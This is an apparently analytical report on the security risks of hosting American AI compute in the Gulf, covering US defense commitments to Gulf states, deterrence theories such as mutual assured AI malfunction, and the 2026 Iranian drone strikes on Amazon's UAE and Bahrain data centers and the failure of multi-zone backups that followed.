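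The comparison is rough, because different presidents made the two decisions and the 2024 strikes hit targets outside Iran. But it fits Schelling's account of West Berlin, where the garrison was useful because its members could die. It also fits what happened in 2025 at Al Udeid, where about 10,000 Americans normally serve. After Washington had moved people and aircraft out of danger, Iran could fire on the base without starting a larger war. A data center needs far fewer people than an air base, and most of them do not have to be American.

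Better evidence for the insurance argument comes from the 1980s. During the Iran–Iraq war, Kuwait put 11 of its oil tankers under the American flag so that the US Navy would escort them. In October 1987 an Iranian missile hit one of them, the *Sea Isle City*, and injured its American captain and several crew members. American warships destroyed two Iranian oil platforms in response. The tankers were Kuwaiti property in all but registration, so they resemble Emirati-owned chips that run American models.

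This suggests that commercial property can act as a tripwire if the US government publicly adopts it. Washington had openly given the tankers its flag and an armed escort. Even then, this protection made retaliation likely but did not prevent attacks, and a mine damaged a tanker on the first convoy. In early 2026, the US government had not publicly adopted the AI campuses in any comparable way.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have proposed "digital embassies", which CSIS describes as arrangements under which foreign governments and companies could keep their data and systems under their own national laws, wherever the data center is. This would settle which country's courts can demand the data. But a data center in Abu Dhabi would still be on Emirati soil, not American, and a missile strike on it would still be a strike on the UAE.

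### Whether Iran would hold back

American retaliation can deter Iran only if Iran expects it and cares about it. Cook's argument works best in peacetime, when Iran can avoid retaliation by not attacking, and works poorly if the United States attacks first. Qatar was on better terms with Tehran than most of its neighbors were, but Iran fired at Qatari territory in June 2025 because of the American base that was meant to keep Qatar safe. The base was probably also a reason for Iran to give warning and keep the attack small.

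Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, but the base also did not stop Israel, an American partner, from bombing a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha in September 2025.

When Semafor quoted Cook on 25 February 2026, as American forces were massing in the region, it reasonably called the idea of AI as protection untested. Cook claimed that AI would protect Gulf states and their rulers, while critics mostly worried about the data centers. Both could be right. If Washington needs the UAE more, it is more likely to retaliate for an attack on any Emirati target, which might make an oil terminal or a desalination plant safer. But hosting a campus also gives Iran a new target with strong enough American ties to be worth attacking.

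### What the United States had formally promised

Cook thought the Gulf states would not need formal guarantees once they had AI. They sought guarantees anyway, and by the end of 2025 they had obtained a mixed set.

Qatar obtained the strongest US security commitment of the Gulf states. On 29 September 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, under which the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to US peace and security. The United States will respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", which may be diplomatic, economic or, if necessary, military. The order also directs the Pentagon to keep joint plans with Qatar for a rapid response. A large data center would presumably count as critical infrastructure.

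The order obliges the government to respond but not to fight, since a president could decide that sanctions were appropriate. America's treaty with Japan also leaves room for judgment, but the Senate approved it, and tens of thousands of American troops in Japan make it hard to ignore. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but says the next president could easily reverse it. Nashua Telegraph's *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar* (2025) describes the order as a response to Israel's attack on Doha and says it is unclear how much weight the pledge would carry. On the day of the order, Israel's prime minister promised not to violate Qatari sovereignty again, and Washington released a Gaza peace plan that Qatar had helped negotiate.

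Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States on 18 November 2025. The White House's public summary says that the agreement strengthens deterrence, makes it easier for American defense companies to work in the kingdom, and brings Saudi money to help cover American costs. It does not say what Washington would do if someone attacked Saudi Arabia. Trump also named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, a status that helps a country buy American weapons but carries no promise to defend it. Two months earlier, Riyadh had signed a pact with Pakistan that treats aggression against either country as aggression against both, a commitment it did not have from Washington.

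The UAE had a weaker American security commitment than either. President Biden had named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a title that only India shared. In May 2025, in the same week that the AI campus was unveiled, the American and Emirati defense ministries signed a letter of intent to develop the partnership. The designation and the letter cover training, exercises and joint work on military technology, but neither contains a promise to defend the UAE.

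Bahrain, where Amazon runs data centers, had an older agreement with the United States. It is legally binding, but if an outside power attacks, it requires the parties only to meet immediately at a senior level and decide on a response.

| Host | Main commitment | What the United States must do after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Executive order, September 2025 | Treat it as a threat to American security and take "appropriate" measures |
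| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement, November 2025 | Nothing specific in the public summary |
| UAE | Major Defense Partner, 2024; letter of intent, May 2025 | Nothing |
| Bahrain | Security agreement, September 2023 | Meet at once and agree on a response |

If hosting compute earned American guarantees, the UAE should have come first in this table. But the guarantee went to Qatar, which did not set up its national AI company until late 2025. Qatar had a large air base at Al Udeid, a record of mediation that Washington valued, and a recent grievance. Semafor likewise attributed the American commitments to Qatar and Saudi Arabia to traditional diplomatic lobbying rather than investment pledges. This is probably the best pre-war evidence against the insurance argument, but it is not conclusive, because the AI deals were only months old and Qatar had hosted Al Udeid for years before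 gaining anything from it.

### The warnings before the war

Sam Winter-Levy and Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the opposite view in a July 2025 Washington Post article, "The gulf is not the place to build the world's AI infrastructure". Winter-Levy (2025) wrote when he introduced the article that the deals would put a key part of the world's AI infrastructure in places highly vulnerable to drones, yet physical security had "barely registered in the public debate". The published terms of the agreements support his complaint.

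Drones increase the number of possible attackers. The Houthis hit Abu Dhabi in 2022 from well over 1,000 km away, and a state could use such a group to attack while denying responsibility, which makes retaliation harder to justify. A Patriot interceptor also costs about $4 million and a Shahed drone perhaps one hundredth of that, so even a successful defense can become too expensive to sustain if the attacks continue.

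Writing for CSIS shortly before the war, Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin expected data centers, and the power plants and cables that serve them, to become targets. Iran and its partners had attacked pipelines, refineries and oil fields in earlier conflicts. Yacoubian and Zabin were particularly worried about concentration, which had made the 2019 attack on Saudi oil so damaging. In 2024, cuts to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted roughly a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The Houthis denied cutting them, and ships' anchors can cause the same damage. A 5 GW campus would similarly concentrate American compute on one site.

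Marks, writing in the first days of the war, thought such warnings could be overstated. In his view, a data center is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than a refinery or a desalination plant, and the Gulf states have defended those for decades. He thought the real question was whether they would protect data centers with the same defenses or treat them as commercial property. He also pointed out that Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, recovered from the 2019 attack because it had spare capacity and reserves.

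That recovery is less reassuring for AI than for oil. Aramco kept its customers supplied partly by selling oil from storage, but computing time can't be stored. An AI company could only turn to capacity at other sites that was idle or doing less urgent work, and in 2025 developers were buying every chip they could get. Marks is right that air defenses could cover a campus as well as a refinery. But an American company can choose where to put its chips, whereas a refinery has to be near the oil it processes or in the country that uses its products.

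Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, had already suggested other places. They thought that faster permits would let companies build more in the United States, and that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had plenty of energy for the rest. They proposed letting American companies build some data centers in the Gulf while keeping their largest and most advanced operations elsewhere. They were writing mainly about China and dependence on autocratic governments, but the same limit would help against Iran by reducing what an attacker could gain from a strike. It would also give Washington less to protect, and so less reason to defend the Gulf states.

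Yacoubian and Zabin also worried that the campuses would bind Washington to the Gulf "much more tightly than current doctrine acknowledges". The National Security Strategy of 2025 had described the Middle East as less important to the United States than it used to be, partly because America now exports more oil than it imports. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compared the tie that compute would create with the dependence on oil that had led one president after another to accommodate the region's rulers.

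Cook described much the same entanglement and counted it as a gain for the Gulf. The disagreement was therefore partly about whose interests to consider. Hosting American compute is valuable to Abu Dhabi as insurance only if it could one day draw the United States into a war it would otherwise have avoided, which an American strategist has good reason to dislike. Washington could keep its freedom to stay out, but then hosting the compute would not protect Abu Dhabi when it needed help.

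Before the war, the exposure argument was better supported than the insurance argument with regard to the campuses themselves. It relied on past attacks and measurable distances, while the insurance argument relied on an American reaction that three earlier attacks had not produced. The exposure argument was weaker as a forecast of Iran's intentions, because the attackers in 2019 and 2022 had chosen oil and transport targets, and no state was known before 2026 to have bombed a large commercial data center to hurt its foreign owner.

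### Leverage over chips, land and power

The United States and its hosts could also put pressure on each other. Kody McKinley, a US Army special operations veteran, described the American leverage in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). He called data centers "the new military bases" and thought they could do some of the quiet work of the bases that Washington was closing or consolidating. His main example was Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, which also brought an American board seat, deeper audits and the removal of Huawei equipment. Washington's license for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the UAE restricted access by staff from embargoed countries. McKinley wanted future contracts to cut a partner's computing quota automatically if a forbidden company or person gained access.

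This gave Washington real influence over the Gulf states' dealings with China. But a data center is a poor substitute for an air base because it brings no soldiers or interceptors. If Washington replaced bases with data centers, it would gain a say in what equipment its partners buy, but the partners would lose the part of the American presence most likely to protect them. McKinley recognised some of the danger when he warned that data centers which extend American influence could become single points of failure, and that a major outage would damage partners' trust and help China.

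Washington had the most control over chips that had not yet shipped. In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that Washington could bargain hard because China could not make a better offer. Georgia Adamson of CSIS told The Cipher Brief the same month that once the chips have left, "you really are not getting them back anytime soon".

The hosts' freedom to change the rules strengthened their control of the sites. In the same article, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security explained that the Saudi and Emirati governments can build quickly because they can override their own laws overnight when the national interest requires it. But they can also use that power to impose new rules, for instance to demand better terms from the company using a site.

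Economists use the term "obsolescing bargain" for a pattern drawn mostly from the history of oil and mining. A foreign company is in a strong position before it invests, because the host wants its money and skill. Once it has sunk a mine or built a refinery, it cannot leave without abandoning the asset, and the host can raise taxes or take over the business. If that pattern holds, American leverage over the UAE should decline with every building that G42 finishes.

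AI chips differ from a mine in two ways that favor Washington. They lose much of their commercial value within several years, so the host has to keep returning for new ones, and Emirati ownership of the hardware at Stargate UAE would make much of the sunk investment the host's own. The hosts also cannot imitate the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Yacoubian and Zabin point out that one country cannot capture compute at a single point, as it can oil, because the chips, software, energy and data centers are in different hands. If Abu Dhabi closed its campus to American companies, they would lose capacity and money, but most of their computing would continue elsewhere.

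The hosts' other strength is capital, which may be more useful for deterrence. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* counts Gulf investment in American AI among the benefits to the United States. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* likewise describes the Gulf as a partner that can finance AI infrastructure as well as buy it. Investments in Texas give American companies and politicians a reason to care about the UAE's welfare, and those investments are beyond the reach of Iranian drones. If Abu Dhabi mainly wanted influence in Washington, it could have gained much of it by investing in the United States, without putting a campus within Iran's range.

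Leverage over a contract does not easily turn into protection from a third party. The UAE could threaten to close the campus unless Washington defended it, but closing it would wreck the UAE's plan to become a center of AI and give Iran the result it would want from an attack. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from a host that refused to help it against Iran, but that would make the host safer only if joining the fight made it safer. Gulf governments most needed influence over the decision to go to war. They put a great deal of diplomatic effort into preventing the war, according to Marks, but it began anyway. By July 2026, Just Security judged that the AI deals had not committed the United States to defending the Gulf.

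## 2025 and 2026: overseas compute in theories of deterrence between the United States and China

Iran can attack an American AI campus in the Gulf more easily than China can, but China has a stronger reason to care about what the chips there produce. "Superintelligence Strategy" set out the best-known theory of how great powers might deter each other over AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in March 2025, two months before Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The theory assumes that each power could wreck the other's AI projects. Its critics doubt that either would risk bombing the other's homeland. A campus in a third country might be easier to attack without starting a great-power war.

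### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close to building one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

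The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. For faster results, an attacker could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants. The next step would be physical attacks on the data centers, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. The final step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

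The paper also recommends building large data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on one would not put a city in the crossfire. The superpowers put missile silos far from their big cities for the same reason. The paper leaves open which country a data center should be in. Abu Dhabi does poorly on remoteness because the UAE is small and its cities, ports and American air base are all close together.

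Under MAIM, the clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program rather than to nuclear retaliation, because the attacker acts before the danger matures.

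### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Three RAND researchers published an early critique, and one of them restated it later. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and fears that constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would call for an attack.

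Other critics raised practical problems. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could move its training to another site after a strike, and that fear of retaliation might prevent the strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better surveillance and security may eventually defeat covert sabotage. MAIM would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

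Hendrycks and Khoja replied that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. They wrote that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to notice and act. They did not think a deterrent needs an exact red line, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattacks on it would bring retaliation. They blamed misperception and panic on the race to superintelligence itself, and argued that inspections and agreed steps of escalation would make the race less dangerous.

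The reply about red lines is persuasive, but it does not answer RAND's objection that even if every data center is vulnerable, a rival may not be able to disable enough of them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimated the odds that the deterrence argument holds, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Together, these imply a probability of about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, but his doubts about the attack itself matter here because several of them apply mainly to American soil.

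### Why a campus in the Gulf might be an easier target

Both sides of the MAIM debate mostly had in mind targets in the United States and China, so applying their arguments to Abu Dhabi requires some extrapolation.

Delaney expects that China would fear fierce retaliation for a physical strike on American soil. This suggests that it would fear retaliation less for a strike in the Gulf, where Washington could call the damage an attack on a partner's property. The mild American responses to the attacks on Saudi Arabia in 2019 and Abu Dhabi in 2022 support this inference, although those attackers were not a nuclear-armed rival, and an attack by China would alarm Washington far more.

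Delaney also points out that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear, so a missile headed for Texas might look like the start of a nuclear war. A missile headed for the Gulf would not threaten an American city, so that mistake is less likely. The comparison with the Gulf is again an extrapolation from his point, and it leaves out India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons and would be watching the same launch.

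China could also leave the attack to others, such as Iran or the Houthis. Delaney mentions proxy wars as a way to pressure a rival, though he does not discuss using a proxy against a data center. In April 2025 the State Department accused a Chinese satellite company of supplying images that helped the Houthis target American ships. The company denied it. Similar help for an attack on a data center would require little of Beijing and be hard to prove. But Iran and the Houthis have their own aims, and Beijing could not count on them to attack at the right moment or to stop when asked.

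An attacker who used saboteurs or drones would benefit from doubt about who was responsible. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes secretly hiring local criminals to cut fiber cables or damage a grid connection. If that happened in the Gulf, most people would suspect Iran first. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues note in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that Washington can usually trace major cyber operations but finds it harder to prove its case in public. China could not hide its responsibility for a ballistic missile launched from its territory, because American satellites would detect where it came from.

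The campus may also be easier to spy on than one in Texas. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists foreign intelligence services, insiders and the host's legal powers among the risks of building abroad. Under MAIM, some of this visibility would be useful, because a rival who can see that a site is used only to answer users' questions has less reason to attack it.

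### Why China might prefer to leave it standing

A Chinese attack on American compute in Abu Dhabi, unlike one in Texas, would harm a business partner of China as well as its rival. The Middle East supplied about half of China's imported crude oil before the war. China's trade with the UAE passed $100 billion in 2024, and several hundred thousand Chinese citizens live there. Most other residents are also foreigners, many from India and Pakistan, so a strike that went wrong could kill citizens of several countries that had no part in the dispute. An attack would also push the Gulf monarchies toward Washington while Beijing was competing for their business. These interests are well documented, but concluding that they would restrain China in a crisis over superintelligence is an extrapolation, since a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept the loss of a trading partner.

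China could gain more by stealing from the campus than by sabotaging it. Brookings warns that the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, could speed up rivals, "especially China". Delaney thinks China may expect to keep up with American AI partly through such theft, which would reduce its need for sabotage. A working campus with a Chinese informant inside would then be more useful to Beijing than a ruined one. China could also ask the Emirati government to restrict what American companies do there, which would be much less risky than theft or sabotage.

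The most serious objection to an attack is that it might achieve little. If an American company trained its decisive model in Texas, destroying the Abu Dhabi campus would leave that project running. But the distinction between training and inference is not entirely clear, because an intelligence recursion would consist largely of AI models doing research, and running those models is inference. Brookings therefore groups "inference for research" with training when it assesses which foreign sites are sensitive. Chips meant for ordinary users in Asia could run this research if their operator allowed it, and China might not be able to tell.

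### How much American compute is at risk

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It also reports that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $670 billion would buy nearly 18 GW. Some of the money goes to foreign sites or ordinary cloud services, so this figure only indicates scale.

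The table uses an assumed US AI capacity of 20 to 40 GW at the end of 2026, roughly what one to two years of spending at that rate would build. Another four years at the same pace would bring the total to about 100 GW in 2030. The 200 MW figure covers the first part of Stargate UAE, and the 5 GW figure covers the whole planned campus.

| Capacity on American soil | Loss of 200 MW, as a share | Loss of 5 GW, as a share |
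|---|---|---|
| 20 GW (low assumption, end of 2026) | 1% | 25% |
| 40 GW (high assumption, end of 2026) | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 GW (about 2030) | 0.2% | 5% |

The 25% and 12.5% figures cannot occur in practice, because American capacity will have grown by the time G42 finishes the campus. So the realistic ones are up to 1% for an attack on the first 200 MW and about 5% for an attack on the completed campus. Local opposition and shortages of grid capacity might slow American construction, which would raise the second figure.

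The effect on training depends on what companies do after the loss. Suppose that in 2030 American companies use 50 GW at home for training and research, 50 GW at home for inference, and 5 GW in Abu Dhabi for inference. An even split at home is plausible, since McKinsey modeling cited by Brookings projects that inference will overtake training in energy demand in 2027, though other analysts consider the trend unclear. Losing Abu Dhabi would remove 5 of 55 GW of inference, or 9%. If companies accepted slower service or raised prices, training would lose no capacity. If they instead moved 5 GW from training to inference to maintain service, training capacity would fall by 10%, and a 90-day training run would take 100 days.

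The same calculation for 200 MW, using the low assumption for 2026, gives a 2% cut in training and a two-day delay. Both delays are far shorter than the six months that Delaney uses as his test of successful sabotage. Users would notice more than researchers, especially those in the Gulf and South Asia whose requests would have to travel farther. Customers whose data must by law stay in the country might lose service entirely.

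If the campus were running one very large training job, the loss would be much more serious. If an attack came halfway through a 90-day run that used all 5 GW, the company could resume from a saved copy, but only where it had enough free capacity. With 2.5 GW, the remaining 45 days of work would take 90, a delay of about six weeks. With only 1 GW, it would take 225 days, a delay of six months. China's interest in attacking the site would therefore depend far more on the kind of work done there than on its advertised size.

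### A first strike or a limited warning

One-sided exposure of American compute abroad gives China little incentive for a disarming first strike. In nuclear strategy, exposed weapons give an enemy a reason to strike first because destroying them removes the means of retaliation. If the United States lost a data center in Abu Dhabi, it could still retaliate with its missiles and submarines, and it would keep about 95% of its AI capacity.

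Placing American compute in the Gulf could make a smaller attack more tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that a state can use early acts of escalation to signal that a rival has crossed a line. A Gulf campus would be a suitable target for such a signal because it is expensive, well known and outside American territory. Washington would also find it hard to reply in kind. Chinese companies rent some computing capacity in Southeast Asia, but usually in other people's buildings, so an American president would have to choose between striking mainland China, which might look excessive, and a lesser response such as sanctions. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described a similar problem in 1965, now called the stability–instability paradox. When both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones.

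The two governments might disagree about how small the attack was. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is tied so closely to economic and military power that an attack on it may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. China might intend the attack as a warning about superintelligence, while the United States might see it as the start of a campaign against American computing.

Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once a war over Taiwan had begun, and the same should hold for the Gulf. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so during such a war the United States could not easily replace lost compute, and even 200 MW would be more valuable. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the largest campuses will become high-value targets and that new data center hubs will alter defense planning, particularly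 in the Indo-Pacific.

Proponents of MAIM and their critics at RAND would probably also disagree about whether this exposure is desirable. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and they advise against protecting them so heavily that the protection looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure so that no attack could succeed. Abu Dhabi is poorly suited to MAIM's purpose because it makes American compute vulnerable to Iran, which might attack for reasons unconnected with superintelligence. The campus could serve Mazarr's purpose if it were one of many interchangeable sites, but would defeat that purpose if it held work that could not continue elsewhere.

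Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare overseas compute with air power. A country that relies on another nation's airfield may lose access to it in a crisis, even if it owns the aircraft. They also suggest that governments may come to list enemy data centers as they once listed airfields and missile silos.

### Proposals for a declared American policy

Several proposals in 2026 called on Washington to say in advance how it would treat an attack on AI infrastructure. The boldest came from Emily Harding, a former intelligence official, after Iran struck Amazon's data centers in March. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, she argued that the United States should treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. She would leave the list of companies vague and respond to the first test with "decisive force". She also suggested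 that the government might act as a backup insurer if commercial policies did not cover acts of war.

Harding's policy implicitly covers sites abroad, since attacks in the UAE and Bahrain prompted it. But it protects the assets of American companies, and G42 probably owns the chips in Stargate UAE. Taken literally, the policy might cover an Amazon building in the UAE but not Stargate, the country's largest AI campus. Including facilities that American companies operate, as well as those they own, would close this gap, but it would also commit Washington to defending equipment that belongs to a foreign state-backed company.

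Gekker and colleagues, most of them from RAND and the security company Irregular, proposed a more cautious national AI deterrence strategy, which the experts they consulted ranked above every other priority they considered. It would consist of a detailed, mostly classified internal policy and a shorter public declaration, backed by responses such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties. The proposal covers theft, sabotage and coercion aimed at American AI systems and infrastructure, but does not specify whether this includes infrastructure in other countries. It mentions companies' international operations only as a possible source of tension between security and business. Gekker and colleagues also warned that naming AI assets as strategic could show adversaries where the United States is vulnerable.

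According to Latitude Media, Trump had already signed an order in July 2025 that declared domestic data centers critical national security infrastructure and told federal agencies to speed up their permits. Because the order deals with permits, it does not help a site in Abu Dhabi or threaten anyone who attacks one in Texas.

Other researchers would rather reduce the motive for an attack than threaten punishment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making American AI resilient enough that attacking it would not be worthwhile. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that Washington could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival and build that limit into its AI systems. They concede that such promises are hard to believe, because a state that gained overwhelming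 power might no longer care about the consequences of breaking them. Even a believable promise would probably do little to protect Abu Dhabi, since it addresses a fear of superintelligence, while Iran had more immediate reasons to attack.

In August 2026, Brookings treated new American commitments to defend foreign data centers as a risk of building too many of them, and it did not propose a declaration. It planned to spend the next nine months studying which kinds of work are safe to place in which countries. Restricting the Gulf sites to work that companies can move elsewhere would limit the damage from an attack by either Iran or China. A declaration would have to convince both governments that Washington would fight over a data center in Abu Dhabi. China would be much harder to convince than Iran, because retaliation against China could lead to nuclear war.

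## March 2026: the strikes on Amazon's data centers

### The first three days

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, as The Stack reported. Iran responded the same day by firing on the Gulf states. The UAE detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones in the first attack, according to Gulf News' *UAE intercepts 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones in Iranian attack*. Iran aimed at American bases and at places with no American forces.

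At about 16:30 local time on 1 March, unidentified "objects" hit a building in one of Amazon's three UAE availability zones, according to a notice from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*. The building caught fire, and firefighters cut power to it and its generators while they put the fire out, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. By the next morning, a second UAE zone had lost power. AWS recorded its first faults in Bahrain at 8:56 that morning, 2 March, according to *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Pingoru's archive of AWS status updates.

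Some accounts, including RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, put the UAE strikes before dawn, probably because of a time-zone error. AWS dates its notices in Pacific time, and 4:30 a.m. in Seattle is 4:30 p.m. in Abu Dhabi. The same difference would explain why many reports date the Bahrain damage to 1 March.

AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, when it wrote that they had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a strike "in close proximity" had damaged one in Bahrain. RUSI attributes the Bahrain damage to debris. The strikes damaged buildings and cut their power supply, and in some places the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. The strikes were the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud company, according to the Uptime Institute, a data center research organisation quoted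 in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

None of the three sites was one of the new AI campuses. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Local businesses used them for ordinary computing such as banking and delivery apps. Stargate UAE was still under construction. The strikes are good evidence of how data centers hold up when hit, but as far as anyone has reported, they did not reduce the United States' capacity to train advanced AI.

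### Why losing two zones defeated the backup plan

AWS builds each region from at least three availability zones. According to Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*, the zones are within 100 km of each other but far enough apart that one natural disaster is unlikely to affect two of them. AWS limits the distance because copies of the same data must stay synchronized, and distance adds delay.

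A careful customer keeps a copy of its data in each zone. Many databases with three copies accept a change only when at least two have recorded it. If one zone fails, the other two still form a majority and the service continues, often without users noticing. If two fail, the database cannot verify that the remaining copy is up to date, so it stops accepting changes even though the building holding that copy is undamaged.

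AWS reported on 3 March that two of its three zones in the UAE were "significantly impaired" and that the third was working normally. Some services in the third zone still suffered because they depended on the other two, and for a time customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region. The database company MongoDB, which runs its service on Amazon's machines, warned in its log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that databases held only in the UAE region might be completely unavailable. It advised customers to add copies in another region, which could restore the majority of working copies a database needs to accept new data.

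The plan relied on zones failing independently. If each of the three zones has a 1% chance of failing on a given day and the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing at least two on the same day is about 1 in 3,400. A war makes the failures related, because the same attacker can reach every zone. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) likewise attributes the failure of the standard cloud backups to damage at several sites at once.

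Customers with copies in another country did much better. MongoDB expected those using several regions to notice little or nothing. Kong, whose software manages traffic between other programs, had not been running its Middle East service across several regions. By the evening of 2 March it had set up a read-only replacement in another region, so customers could not yet change their settings, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

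AWS advised all customers in the two regions to move their workloads to the United States, Europe or Asia. This was harder for banks and public bodies, which are often legally required to keep data in the country. In this war, such rules could keep every copy within range of the same drones, even though they are meant to protect data from foreign governments.

### What failed, and the long recovery

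The faults disrupted AWS's main products, including rented computers (EC2), file storage (S3), several databases, and the control panel that customers use to manage them. The damage affected businesses, financial institutions and government entities, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). People in the UAE could not open banking and food-delivery apps. The immediate victims were therefore mostly Gulf residents, although an American company owned the cloud service.

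AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew quickly. Around midday on 2 March it expected recovery in Bahrain to take "many hours", and by late afternoon "at least a day". That night it warned that recovery in both countries would be "prolonged". Its engineers tried to restore file storage and databases through software changes while the buildings were out of action, and prioritized the tools customers needed to get their data out.

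A second zone in Amazon's Bahrain region failed on 23 March, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log kept by the networking company Alkira. Amazon confirmed that the conflict had disrupted the region but did not describe the damage. Its public status page still showed an update from 3 March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. By 1 April, MongoDB's customers in Bahrain could not run their databases, move them or restore them from local backups. The same day, another Iranian drone hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report cited in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*.

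On 30 April AWS announced that recovery in both countries would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). AWS described the UAE region as "unable to reliably support customer applications". According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), the status page listed 37 disrupted services there, and a spokesperson confirmed that the notice was about the March damage, not a new attack.

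AWS issued its latest notices on 15 September, six and a half months after the first fire. In the UAE, it cannot restore data that customers kept only in the first zone to be hit. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS cannot restore data kept only in the Bahrain region. The damage there covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026). Most customers had already restored their systems elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and promised news "in the coming months", but for Bahrain it promised only an update in early 2027.

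The September notice for the UAE, reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, lists all three zones as affected, including the one that was working normally on 3 March, but does not explain when or why that zone failed. Some of the losses in that month's Bahrain notice may date from after March, because Iran claimed another strike there in July and satellite images showed damage at two facilities, according to ICT Business.

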